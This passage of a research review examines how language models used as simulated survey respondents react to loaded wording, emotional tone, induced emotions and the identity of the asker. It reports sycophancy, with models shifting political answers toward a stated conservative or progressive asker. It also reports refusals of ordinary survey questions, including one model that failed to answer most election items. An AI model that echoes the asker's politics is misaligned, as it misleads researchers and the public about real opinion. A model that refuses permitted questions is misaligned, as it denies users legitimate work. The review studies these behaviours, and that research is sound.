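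Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did not vary the wording of the questions, but they did change single details of the personas. Switching a persona between manager and non-manager moved the simulated answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real managers and non-managers. The compressed answers therefore still moved by about the right amount when the persona changed, but it is unclear whether they would do the same when a question became more loaded.

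The study's closest equivalent to a wording test was translation. Giving the same personas the questionnaire in English instead of Lithuanian changed the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 between two identical runs. No bilingual employees answered both versions, so it is unclear whether real people's answers would have changed less.

### Should a simulated respondent resist loaded words?

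Some users might prefer a simulated respondent that isn't influenced by loaded words. Pollsters try to avoid such words because they can change people's answers, making it harder to learn what people think about an issue. Tjuatja and colleagues acknowledge that insensitivity could help in simulating a "bias-resistant" user, though not in simulating people in general.

Predicting a poll and checking a draft questionnaire are different aims and need different tests. A simulation meant to predict a poll should shift its answers when the public does, even if the public's reaction is unreasonable. If a researcher uses it to check a draft questionnaire, a simulated respondent that never reacts to wording would be misleading, because it would answer loaded and neutral questions the same way and the loaded ones would pass the check.

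A model can give the same answer under different wordings and still be biased. If it put the share saying "too little" at 40 percent for both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor," it would be stable, but it would be equally stable at 10 or 90 percent. Stability alone doesn't show which figure is closest to what people would say after careful thought.

Even an ideal unbiased respondent with no emotional reaction should answer the two phrases somewhat differently, because they partly refer to different things. GPT-4o-mini's steady ratings of the moral scenarios show the danger of rewarding a model simply for giving stable answers.

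### Why some studies find flattening and others exaggeration

The table compares five studies that tested models against people or against established human tendencies.

| Study | Persona | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tjuatja and colleagues | None | Wording and format of survey questions | Weak, reversed and unrelated reactions |
| Schröder and colleagues | None | A few words that altered the meaning | 19 to 57 percent of the human shift |
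| Ge and colleagues | None | Winnings became losses | Reasoning models barely reacted, conversational models reacted more than people |
| Hoq and Weninger | Based on real participants | A credibility label on a headline | GPT-5.2 close to people, Llama 3.2 far too strong |
| Bang, Kim and Min | Demographic or richer | A senator's argument | Three to six times the human effect |

The two studies with personas also added text for the respondent to take into account, while the three without personas made shorter or simpler changes. The contrast between the two groups could come from the personas, the added text or both. None of the five studies tested the same loaded term on one model with and without a persona, which would help separate these explanations.

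Training clearly affects how models react to wording, but not always in the same direction. Post-training weakened the reaction to "forbid" in Llama 2, while Cheung and colleagues found strong biases in the chat version of Llama 3.1 but not in the base model. Both results may partly reflect a tendency towards one answer. The Llama 2 base models probably said "yes" too often, and the Llama 3.1 chat model said "no" too often. Extra reasoning when answering seems to matter less than training. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė raised the reasoning effort of six models, only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 changed their answers clearly more than chance would explain.

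The rest of the prompt can also change the answers. Richer personas reduced the exaggeration in the spending experiment, although they also made the prompt longer. In the Lithuanian survey, asking about each topic separately instead of giving the whole questionnaire at once moved Llama 4 Maverick's answers by more than a standard deviation. A wording effect measured with one question per prompt may therefore differ from the effect in a full questionnaire.

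The same model can show no wording effect or an exaggerated one, depending on how the researcher records its answers. Suppose a loaded term raises the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.8. A program that always takes the most likely answer records "yes" both times and shows no effect. If the probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the program records a switch from "no" to "yes", an effect of 100 percentage points. Sampling answers according to their probabilities would show an effect of about 20 points in both cases. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gives a real example from a model called Jev. In one gain and loss problem, all 1,000 of its choices favoured the certain option, so the choices alone showed no effect, but loss wording lowered the probability it gave to the risky option by about 11 points.

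The task also limits what a study can find. A model that already gives the same answer almost every time has little room to react, unlike one whose answers are evenly divided. A reversed question tests whether the model follows the logic, an argument gives it new reasons, and a loaded term may do neither. A model may therefore flatten wording effects on one of these tasks and exaggerate them on another.

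Finally, the reported size of an effect depends on the unit of measurement. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only a persona's gender, the average effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.40 relative to the spread of the model's own changes, but only 0.10 in human standard deviations.

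## Emotional tone and induced emotion

The senator's arguments about spending mixed emotional language with reasons. To test emotion by itself, a researcher has to keep the question the same and change only its emotional context. The asker can sound cheerful or irritated, the prompt can include an emotional appeal to the respondent, or the respondent can already be sad or angry about something else. Psychologists call a feeling with an unrelated cause incidental emotion. For example, anger at being cut off in traffic might lead a driver to give a harsher answer about welfare.

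### Upbeat and sceptical versions of a question

Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, wrote 52 questions in neutral, positive and negative versions and put all 156 prompts to GPT-4. GPT-4 had no persona. It answered each prompt once, then rated its own answer as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the percentage of answers that received each rating.

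| Version of the question | Positive answer | Neutral answer | Negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50.0 | 48.1 | 1.9 |
| Neutral | 15.4 | 73.1 | 11.5 |
| Negative | 34.6 | 53.8 | 11.5 |

Positive wording raised the share of positive answers by about 35 percentage points. Negative wording apparently raised it too, by 19 points. Bardol calls the second effect an "emotional rebound" and suggests that training has taught GPT-4 to reassure users who sound discouraged.

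The rebound may come from an error in the table. Elsewhere Bardol counts 14 negative answers to the 52 negative prompts, but the table's 11.5 percent would be 6. The study's totals of 44 positive and 21 negative answers are consistent with 14, not 6. If 14 is correct, the negative prompts drew 27 percent negative answers and 19 percent positive ones. That positive share is close to the 15 percent for neutral prompts, so little of the rebound remains.

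The ratings also measure agreement more than emotion. GPT-4 was asked whether its answer took an affirmative or negative position on the question, so an answer confirming that courts treat minorities more harshly would count as positive even if its tone was grim.

Bardol concludes that tone matters for everyday questions but hardly at all for sensitive ones, such as those about justice, drugs or politics. On a measure of distance between sets of answers, responses to the positive and negative versions were 1.43 apart for everyday topics and 0.53 apart for sensitive ones. The conclusion would matter for polling, since most policy questions are sensitive, but the percentages for sensitive topics don't support it. Negative versions drew 67 percent negative answers and no positive ones, while positive versions drew 40 percent positive answers and no negative ones. Some individual answers were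 stable. For example, GPT-4 doubted that AI could replace teachers, whichever of the three wordings was used.

A more basic problem is that the three versions differ in what they presuppose. The neutral coffee question is "Does coffee improve concentration?" The positive version calls it obvious that coffee does, and the negative version calls the claim dubious and invites the model to agree. Neither contains an emotion word, but both reveal what the asker believes, and a model might go along with that belief whatever the asker's tone. Bardol's study therefore shows that GPT-4 reacted to leading questions, but it can't show that it reacted to emotion. To isolate tone, a researcher could keep the neutral question and put an unrelated outburst before it, such as "My team lost again and I'm furious."

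### An appeal not to refuse

An emotional appeal is a better test because it leaves the question intact. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, to nine models. They asked each model every question in its original form and in eleven altered forms, 25 times per form, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. None of the models had a persona.

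One alteration added "This is very important to my research!" after the answer options, followed by a warning not to refuse. Earlier work by Cheng Li and colleagues had suggested that such emotional phrases could improve models' performance on various tasks. In a survey, one might expect the appeal to reduce refusals.

The emotional appeal reduced refusals only sometimes. Refusals fell slightly or stayed the same in Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B, but rose on most topics in Qwen2.5 and Yi-1.5, both from Chinese companies. The subject of the question could matter far more than the appeal. On questions about elections, Qwen2.5 failed to give a usable answer 91.3 percent of the time even with the original wording.

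The appeal combines an emotional plea with an order, so refusals could have fallen simply because the models followed the order. The rise in refusals from the two Chinese models is harder to explain. Mentioning refusal might have made refusing more likely, or the pressure might have triggered the models' safety training, but the study didn't test either possibility.

Rupprecht and colleagues also compared the appeal with other changes to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the 25 answers to the altered version had exactly the same distribution as the 25 answers to the original.

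| Model | Appeal added | Answer order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 50 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 79 | 53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 74 | 68 |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 52 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 10 |

Reversing the order of the answer options changed the responses of eight of the nine models more than the emotional appeal did. All nine chose an option more often when it was listed last than when it was listed first, and Llama 3.1 8B did so more than twenty times as often. Paraphrasing the question changed the responses of even the largest models, and combining a paraphrase with reversed options was the most disruptive change for every model except Phi-3.5. Emotional appeals therefore seem to matter less than option order, at least in models of this generation.

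These percentages count any change, so they don't show how far the answers moved or in which direction. They also include chance variation, because the study didn't run the original questions a second time as a baseline. The low figures for the two smallest Llama models probably reflect random answering more than any sensitivity to the appeal.

### Sadness and anger before a welfare decision

Tone and appeals come from whoever asks the question, but *Sparks of Rationality* describes attempts to give the model itself an emotion before it makes a decision. The researchers used two methods to induce emotions in open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families.

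In one method, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a person feeling an emotion such as anger, and usually gave it examples of what such a person might express. They varied the emotion's strength with adverbs, as in "highly feeling anger".

The other method changed the model's internal calculations and left the prompt alone. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers took online comments that people had labelled by emotion and trained a simple classifier to tell angry comments from neutral ones using the model's hidden states. This gave them a direction, *v*, that corresponds roughly to "more anger". As the model wrote its reasoning and its answer, they added *βv*/‖*v*‖ to each hidden state in a few chosen layers. Dividing by the length of *v* leaves only its direction, so *β* sets the size of the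 change.

In the welfare task, the model read a short, neutrally worded case, such as that of a patient who needed $225 for home oxygen after pneumonia. It then rated on a five-point scale whether public assistance for the case should increase, decrease or stay the same. The human benchmark is a 2008 study by Deborah Small and Jennifer Lerner, in which sad participants gave more to welfare recipients than participants in a neutral mood, and angry participants gave less. The difference disappeared when participants had to concentrate on something else at the same time, which suggests that the effect depended on how carefully they thought about the case.

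Like people, many of the models recommended more assistance when sad. But anger often increased the assistance they recommended too, the opposite of the human result. In the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning turned on, prompted emotions had no reliable effect, while the internal method significantly increased recommended assistance for both sadness and anger.

The paper reports the size of these effects as Hedges' g (a difference measured in standard deviations), but only in charts. It gives no numerical values for the welfare task, and no human group answered the same cases, so readers can't calculate an effect ratio.

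The researchers suggest that their anger direction may mix anger at a person with outrage on that person's behalf. The cases make this plausible, because people are unlikely to blame a patient who can't afford oxygen. Someone already angry might direct that anger at the hospital or the government and want the patient to get more help. If so, the models' reaction may be less strange than it looks, and people reading these cases might react the same way.

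The two methods differ more clearly on other tasks. When the prompt described even mild fear, the smaller Qwen3 model almost never chose a gamble, however good the odds. With the internal method, the effect of fear was gradual. In bets with equal chances of winning and losing, the weight the model gave to losses relative to gains rose from about 1 to about 1.5 as the researchers increased *β*. They conclude that prompting usually shifts a model's answers in the same direction as people's but too far, while the internal method produces shifts that look more human but are smaller and less reliable.

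The models' written reasoning suggests why prompting overshoots. A Qwen3 model prompted to be angry was asked to choose between $20 and $30. Its reasoning discussed how an angry person ought to answer and concluded that such a person might no longer care, and the model answered that it was indifferent. When anger was added internally instead, the same model's response sounded irritable, but it chose the $30. The prompted model was applying a theory of how angry people behave, and a silicon sample whose persona prompts include "you are angry about rising prices" uses the same method. Every angry persona in such a sample may therefore report what people are supposed to do when angry.

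One task resembled a policy survey with emotional wording. The models rated proposals such as a 1 percent rise in a city's sales tax. Each proposal came with either sad reasons, such as elderly people without heating in winter, or infuriating ones, such as fraudulent claims on public systems. In a 2004 study by David DeSteno and colleagues, people found reasons more persuasive when they matched their own sadness or anger, but mainly if they enjoyed thinking hard. Others gave more support when sad, whichever reasons they read. The models resembled this less reflective group, even when they wrote out long reasoning first, and the pattern was among the most consistent in the study of models. The task can't isolate the effect of emotional language because the reasons differed in content as well as feeling, but it suggests that sadness makes models more supportive of public spending in general.

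### How much anger moves people

Researchers need to know how much an emotion changes people's policy views to judge whether a model overreacts to it. In *Emotions and Policy Views*, Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025) tested this in an experiment for the Social Economics Lab at Harvard, surveying about 3,800 Americans just before the November 2024 presidential election. The results come from an incomplete draft, in which the exact sample size varies.

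One group watched two one-minute videos about a deadly California wildfire. The videos blamed a power company's neglect and the officials who had let the company off lightly. Before each set of policy questions, this group answered an open-ended question about what made them angry. A control group saw no video and answered neutral open-ended questions. A third group answered the questions about anger without seeing the videos.

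The table shows how far each treatment moved people's answers relative to the control group, in standard deviations. The draft measures each policy view by adding up the answers to several questions, so the table divides each total by the number of questions.

| | Videos and angry questions | Angry questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Reported anger | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Negative beliefs about trade | 0.11 | 0.06 |
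| Opposition to free trade | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Support for redistribution | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The videos made people much angrier but changed their policy views only a little. Views on redistribution shifted by about 11 percent of the gap between Harris and Trump voters. This gives a rough standard for simulations. If an anger-inducing prompt shifts a model's answers on taxes by half a standard deviation, the simulation is probably exaggerating the effect.

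Angry people in this experiment became slightly more favourable to redistribution, whereas in Small and Lerner's study they gave less to welfare recipients. Both results can be right if the effect of anger depends on whom people are angry with. Someone angry at a negligent company may want to tax companies, while someone angry at a person they consider lazy may want to cut that person's benefits. A model that recommends more assistance under induced anger in the welfare task therefore contradicts Small and Lerner's finding but fits loosely with the redistribution result.

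Algan and colleagues chose a wildfire because it had nothing to do with trade, immigration or taxes, and argue that this separates the effect of emotion from the content of any policy. The separation is incomplete because the videos had just told people about a company that caused deaths and received a small fine, and the clearest increases in support were for a higher minimum tax on companies and a ban on price gouging. Some respondents may have reacted to that information rather than to their anger.

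A second experiment, on climate change, compared anger with fear. One group saw the videos blaming the power company, and another saw videos of people trapped by fires. The anger videos raised support for climate policies by 0.09 standard deviations per question on average, while the fear videos had no clear effect (0.02). But the fear videos also raised anger by 0.55 standard deviations, and the anger videos also raised fear by 0.51. Blame is again part of the difference, since only the anger videos gave viewers someone to hold responsible.

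"Negative emotion" is therefore too broad a category for simulated respondents. A model that reacted equally to fear and anger could match people's average reaction to upsetting news and still mispredict their reactions to most individual stories.

### Emotion inside the model

The internal method in *Sparks of Rationality* builds on research into how language models represent emotions. In 2025, several of the same researchers published a study of how models infer what a person in a story feels. They found that particular layers carried most of this information and that altering it changed the emotion the model named. The 2026 experiments showed that pushing hidden states toward an emotion can change decisions about money, blame and public assistance, as well as the tone of the text.

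A model told to be angry can infer from the prompt what the researcher wants. Adding a representation of anger directly to the model's hidden states avoids that hint. A change in the answer is then better evidence that the emotional representation itself affects the decision, though it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

The experiments don't show that this happens in an ordinary survey. The researchers chose the emotion, the layers and the strength, *β*, which they tuned to balance a strong emotional effect against readable text. The best values ranged from 8–10 in one model to 80–100 in another, so the same *β* doesn't produce the same amount of anger in every model. Setting *β* too high also harmed the reasoning. In one example, a Qwen3 model steered toward fear repeatedly lost track of the question before giving an answer.

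Nobody in these experiments measured whether reading the word "welfare" moves a model's hidden states towards anger or contempt. Researchers could check this by giving the same model both General Social Survey wordings and comparing how far each moves its hidden states in the anger direction. They could then subtract that difference from the hidden states and see whether the gap between the answers shrinks. If it did, part of the wording effect would come from emotion. If it didn't, the model would more likely be treating the two phrases as names for different programmes. Human surveys can't separate feeling from meaning this way, so the question might be easier to study in a model than in people, although the result would apply only to the model.

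### Changing the feeling a question names

The words "worried", "concerned" and "afraid" may mean different things to respondents, though polls often use them interchangeably. "Concerned" can mean that someone considers a problem important, while "afraid" suggests a personal threat. A simulated respondent's answers should reflect such differences as much as people's answers do.

Algan and colleagues came closest to testing emotional wording on people when they gave one group only angry questions. These kept the subject of the neutral questions and changed only the feeling. On income and wealth, the neutral question asked for people's main considerations, and the angry version asked what made them "really angry and outraged".

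The change affected what people wrote. Among the answers that a GPT model could classify, 59 percent of responses to the neutral question called inequality a major concern. Of the classified responses to the angry question, 42 percent said that the rich get richer while the poor get poorer, the most common reply, and another 20 percent complained about tax loopholes for the rich. Yet people's answers to the policy questions that followed barely changed. Support for redistribution shifted by an average of 0.01 standard deviations, and the margin of error makes a shift of more than about 0.07 in either direction unlikely.

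In Zaller and Feldman's terms, the named feeling changed which considerations came to mind but not the judgment people made from them. This result would be hard for a model to reproduce. If a model writes an indignant paragraph about tax loopholes, that paragraph becomes part of the text from which it predicts its next answer, so the anger may affect that answer much more than it would a person's.

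The trade question is a less useful comparison because only its angry version mentioned China. People's beliefs about trade became slightly more negative after the angry questions alone, but the evidence for that change is weak, and the mention of China could explain it. Answers to a few individual questions on other subjects also shifted slightly. For example, support for an abortion ban fell by 0.09 standard deviations.

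None of these experiments varied the emotion named in a question for both people and models. A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to be asked how worried, how concerned or how afraid they are that someone in their household will lose a job, with the same four answer options each time. It would then ask everyone the same question about spending on unemployment benefits. Answers to the job question would show whether people treat the three words as equivalent, and answers to the spending question would show whether the emotion named affects their views on policy.

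The researchers would build a persona from each participant's details, including employment and income, and test it with each of the three words, starting afresh each time. They would also need a placebo, such as a misspelling of "household", and a repeat of the same prompt. They could have the model answer once directly and once after writing out its reasoning, to see whether the reasoning increases the carry-over.

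The human sample would need about 1,600 people per word, or 4,800 in all, to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations four times out of five. Algan and colleagues had nearly 800 people in each group, if the groups were equal in size, which is enough to reliably detect a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations. Even with the larger sample, the carry-over in people might be too close to zero for a useful effect ratio.

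## Whether the model answers for the person or echoes the asker

An experiment of that kind would show how far a model's answers move, but not why. Suppose a simulated Republican turns against spending when the question uses the word "welfare". The model may be predicting how such a person would react to the word, or it may be matching its answer to what the word suggests about who is asking or what kind of text it is continuing.

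A model can produce the right figure on a familiar question either by answering for the person or by echoing the asker, but the two have different consequences for new questions. If a model echoes the asker, a campaign group that writes a slanted questionnaire will get its own opinion back, presented as the public's.

### Loaded terms in ten policy debates

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested loaded terms. They gave ten models questions set in the United States, Britain and Australia on ten subjects, including immigration, abortion and the war in Gaza. Each question had two versions that used the language of opposite political camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". A second test used slanted premises instead of single terms. The models either answered on a five-point scale or wrote up to 50 words, which three language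 models then scored on the same scale.

The table shows the range of effects across models, in points on that scale. A positive number means answers moved towards the side whose language the question used.

| | Seven open-weight models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded terms, multiple choice | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.16 to 1.01 |
| Loaded terms, open answers | 0.27 to 0.92 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Slanted premises, multiple choice | 0.37 to 1.26 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
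| Slanted premises, open answers | 1.02 to 2.21 | 0.70 to 1.79 |

Averaged over ten models and both formats, the effect was 0.74 points for terms and 1.14 for premises. Every model's answers shifted in the expected direction. General instability would not explain this, because if any rewording could change a model's answers, they would often shift in the wrong direction.

Changing the terms made the open-weight models switch sides on the issue in 16.9 percent of matched pairs and the closed models in 4.2 percent. Switching was more common in multiple choice than in open answers (24.0 versus 9.8 percent for the open-weight models). The closed models differed widely in multiple choice, where GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 percent of pairs, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 percent.

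Some of the terms also imply claims. One question about British military aid refers to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", while the paired version refers to "Russia's special military operation". A careful reader could answer the two differently without being swayed by tone. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that such terms are not strictly equivalent and treat the difference in meaning as part of the signal.

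Macmillan-Scott and colleagues are more cautious about the premises. Their multiple-choice statements are independent claims, so someone can believe both that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits and that immigration depresses wages. The open-weight models' average agreement was 4.29 with statements like the first and 2.47 with statements like the second. Reversing the second score, so that higher always means more favourable to immigration or its equivalent, gives 3.53 and a gap of 0.76. The researchers warn that this gap measures agreement with different claims and doesn't isolate a change of policy stance. In about a fifth of the combinations of topic and country, the models on average agreed with both sets of statements, and those cases accounted for 38 percent of the gap.

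Open-ended answers have a similar problem. A model asked "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" may explain how that could happen, and scorers may then count the explanation as opposition to immigration.

No human respondents answered the questions, and members of the research team only checked a sample of the scores, so we can't tell from the study whether the models reacted more than people would. The models also answered the loaded questions without a persona, so the results show how a loaded word changes a model's own answers but not those of a simulated voter.

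### Telling the model who is asking

In a third test, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues kept the question neutral and put a short biography before it. Changing "liberal" to "conservative" in the biography moved the average answer by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Race, gender, age and education had little effect. This looks like sycophancy, which *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines as aligning with a user's stated or implied views.

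But the prompt is ambiguous, because it begins "I am a Black man in my 40s" and then asks "Do you favor, oppose, or neither favor nor oppose" a policy. The model could read the biography as a description of the user or as a role to play. In a silicon sample, following the biography would be the correct behaviour.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, sometimes with an introduction that explicitly identified the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. A conservative asker lowered that share to between 14 and 43 percent, and a progressive one raised it to between 85 and 93 percent.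 An introduction from a university researcher changed the share by no more than five percentage points.

Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named Democrats' preferred option 75 percent of the time on the 30 most divisive questions. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that models picture a left-leaning asker by default. Their other evidence is weaker, because when the models described the likely asker, they usually named a researcher or pollster and placed this person at 3.9 on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, almost exactly in the middle.

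A model might also have taken "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel think this contributed but doubt that it explains everything, partly because the models that started furthest to the left moved furthest to the right. That pattern is weak evidence against this explanation, because a model that starts further left has more room to move right, whatever the reason.

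Both tests show that models adjust to a person who states their politics, but neither shows that the word "welfare" alone makes a model respond as if the asker were conservative. A loaded word doesn't directly state the asker's opinion or identity. Fu and colleagues also distinguish between yielding to a user's stated opinion and yielding to their identity, and a model prone to one may not be prone to the other.

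### What one changed word leaves open

A split-ballot experiment assigns question wordings at random, so the people who hear "welfare" have, on average, the same incomes, neighbours and opinions as those who hear "assistance to the poor". A simulated person has no such background until the model generates it, and the question's wording is part of the information available to the model when it does.

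In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, since updated with newer models), Gui and Toubia showed this problem with prices. They had GPT-4o mini play a shopper looking at one of 40 products, at prices from zero to twice the normal level. When they asked the model to fill in details missing from the prompt, it gave higher figures for both the price the shopper had paid last time and the price of a competing product if the listed price was higher. About 1,000 Americans answered the same purchase questions. Their willingness to buy fell steadily as the price rose, whereas the simulated shoppers' willingness rose at first and then fell.

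Gui and Toubia attribute the mismatch to an ambiguous prompt. A researcher wants to know P(purchase | do(price)), the chance of a purchase when someone *sets* the price and changes nothing else. The model may instead estimate P(purchase | price), the chance of a purchase when that price *happens to occur*. The model has learned from text about ordinary life, where a high price often goes with an expensive shop or costly rival brands.

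The same thing could happen with a loaded term. The prompt for the 46-year-old Republican from Ohio described earlier doesn't say whether she resents people who receive benefits. Suppose that half of the real women who fit her description do, and that the invented numbers below are the chances of answering "too little."

| | Resents recipients | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| "Welfare" | 0.10 | 0.40 |
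| "Assistance to the poor" | 0.50 | 0.70 |

When the respondents are real women, random assignment puts the same half-and-half mixture in both groups. The averages are 0.25 for "welfare" and 0.60 for "assistance to the poor", a wording effect of 35 points.

Now suppose "welfare" leads the model to simulate a resentful woman 80 percent of the time, and "assistance to the poor" does so 20 percent of the time. The averages become 0.16 (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40) and 0.66 (0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.70). The effect grows to 50 points, although the model predicts exactly how each kind of woman would respond to each wording. The extra 15 points arise because the wording also changes which kind of woman the model simulates.

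The error could also shrink the effect. Suppose the model associated "welfare" with social workers, and so imagined a resentful woman only 20 percent of the time with that word and 80 percent of the time with the other wording. The effect would then fall to 20 points. The same fault could therefore produce an effect ratio of 1.4 on one question and 0.6 on another. A prompt also leaves the asker's identity open, so echoing the asker can be a special case of this problem.

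If Zaller and Feldman are right, a loaded word should change what comes to a respondent's mind, whereas a new price on one product shouldn't change what its rivals cost. A good simulation would keep the respondent's lasting attitudes fixed and let her passing thoughts vary. Researchers can't easily tell whether a model has changed the attitudes or the thoughts.

Adding missing details helps only up to a point. In Gui and Toubia's tests, adding demographic facts made the simulated shoppers more realistic. Adding the price of a rival drink made the shoppers buy Coca-Cola whenever it cost the same or less, and never when it cost more, because the model gave that price too much weight. As the researchers extended the personas from 14 to 30 characteristics, the error fell and then rose. Telling the model that the Ohio woman "does not resent people on benefits" could likewise turn a minor attitude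 into the main reason for her answer.

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the researchers chose the price at random. This reduced the error in every model they tried; for GPT-4o mini, it fell from 0.53 to 0.40. But they also changed the model's assigned role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, which may account for some of the improvement.

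The remedy is also risky for famous wording experiments. One model in Bose's tests showed a framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment, so a model told that half the sample heard "welfare" might reproduce the gap reported in its training data.

### Answers built from a few labels

A model that ignores the asker may still answer differently from the person it simulates. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey, using 31 facts about each participant, 21 of them about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions that the participants had also answered.

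The persona determined the models' answers much more than it determined people's. Its 31 facts accounted for 19 percent of the variation in the human answers. In the simulated answers, they produced variation that equaled 62 percent of the total human variation for Gemini and 47 percent for GPT-5-mini. The models gave the typical answer for a profile well but matched individuals poorly, with correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26 between simulated and real answers.

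Much of the excess came from whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question. On support for reducing income differences, the importance a person placed on equal treatment accounted for 14 percent of the persona's predictive power for real people's answers, compared with 48 percent for Gemini's and 67 percent for GPT-5-mini's. When Suchecki and Florès hid the three most influential facts for each question from GPT-5-mini, the persona explained about half as much of the variation in its answers. In an earlier run that hid only the most influential fact, the second most influential fact usually took its place.

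This suggests another way a loaded term could change an answer. "Assistance to the poor" is close in meaning to a persona's line about helping others, while "welfare" may be closer to a line about party or self-reliance. Changing the term could make the model rely on a different line, even if it infers nothing about the asker and doesn't reproduce a realistic human reaction. Suchecki and Florès didn't vary the wording of their questions, so this is a guess.

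When models simulate Americans, they often rely most on the person's party. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) simulated respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study on 30 policy issues. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, their unfinished draft, describes a comparison of 18 models and reports that the models relied heavily on partisan stereotypes on every issue and used other characteristics much less accurately. This fits the senator experiment, in which the simulated publics were too consistent. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo also show that a party label can mislead. The model's median error in estimating support for a policy was 11 percentage points among Democrats and 29 among Republicans.

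Shor and colleagues also argue that the models fail for unusual combinations such as Black Republicans. Their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly support this. The model's median error was slightly lower for Black Republicans (27 points) than for white Republicans (29 points). But it matched the majority position of Black Republicans on only half of the issues, compared with 83 percent for white Republicans.

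In another test, Shor and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts in each GPT-3.5 Turbo persona 100 times without changing a word. Estimated support for one abortion policy ranged from 21 to 41 percent, though a typical order moved the estimate by about 4 points. Neither the person nor the asker had changed, so under either account, the estimate should not have moved. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now very old, and newer models may be steadier.

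### What post-training changes

People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so post-training on their preferences is the obvious thing to suspect when a model echoes the asker. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from Pew surveys. The models answered in free text as members of groups such as Democrats, Protestants or people with high incomes, and another model sorted the answers into Pew's categories.

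The base models' answers were closer to people's than the post-trained versions' answers were in every comparison. The differences between groups were about 70 percent as large as in people's answers for the base models, and about twice as large for the post-trained versions. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked directly for the percentage of a group choosing each answer, the post-trained versions usually did better. That may help explain why the answers of Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers improved once the model took the role of an expert on customers.

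Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model always plays a helpful assistant first, and that this assistant then plays the Republican. The assistant might exaggerate, as people do when they imitate someone from another party. It would also still be talking to a user, so its answer could shift towards both the persona and the asker. A simpler explanation, which the study can't rule out, is that post-training makes answers less varied. The prompts also differed, as the base models were given an interview transcript to continue and the post-trained models were told to play a role.

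The study did not test wording or agreement with users, so its doubling of group differences doesn't show that wording effects double too. Tjuatja and colleagues did test wording, and found that post-training made Llama 2 *less* sensitive to reworded questions. Removing post-training would not remove every form of echo, either. If articles that use the phrase "illegal immigrants" usually go on to call for stricter rules, a base model given that phrase may do so too, even though it was not trained to please users.

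### People also notice who is asking

Survey researchers have long known that people adjust their answers to the interviewer, so echoing the asker is not clearly a fault in a model. Törnberg and Schimmel cite a 1988 study by Barbara Anderson and colleagues on how the interviewer's race affected Black Americans' answers about race, as well as older research on speakers who adapt a message to their listener's opinions. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) notes that both people and models give more socially acceptable answers when someone seems to be judging them.

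People who hear "welfare" from an interviewer may also guess what the survey's writers think, and those guesses could explain part of the gap in the General Social Survey. If so, a simulated respondent that ignored the asker completely would react too little to the wording. The share of the effect that comes from the asker in the model should be compared with the share in people, but no study has measured both for a loaded term.

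A model might echo the emotion in a question more than a human respondent would, because assistants are trained on millions of exchanges in which the user's approval mattered. A person in a face-to-face interview already has opinions, can be stubborn, and will probably never see the interviewer again.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

To test whether the model is echoing the asker, researchers could introduce both wordings with the same source, for example a university that has asked these questions every few years since the 1970s. If the gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" became much smaller, the model had probably been using the words to guess the source. Other versions could name a conservative or a progressive think tank, as Törnberg and Schimmel did in part of their experiment.

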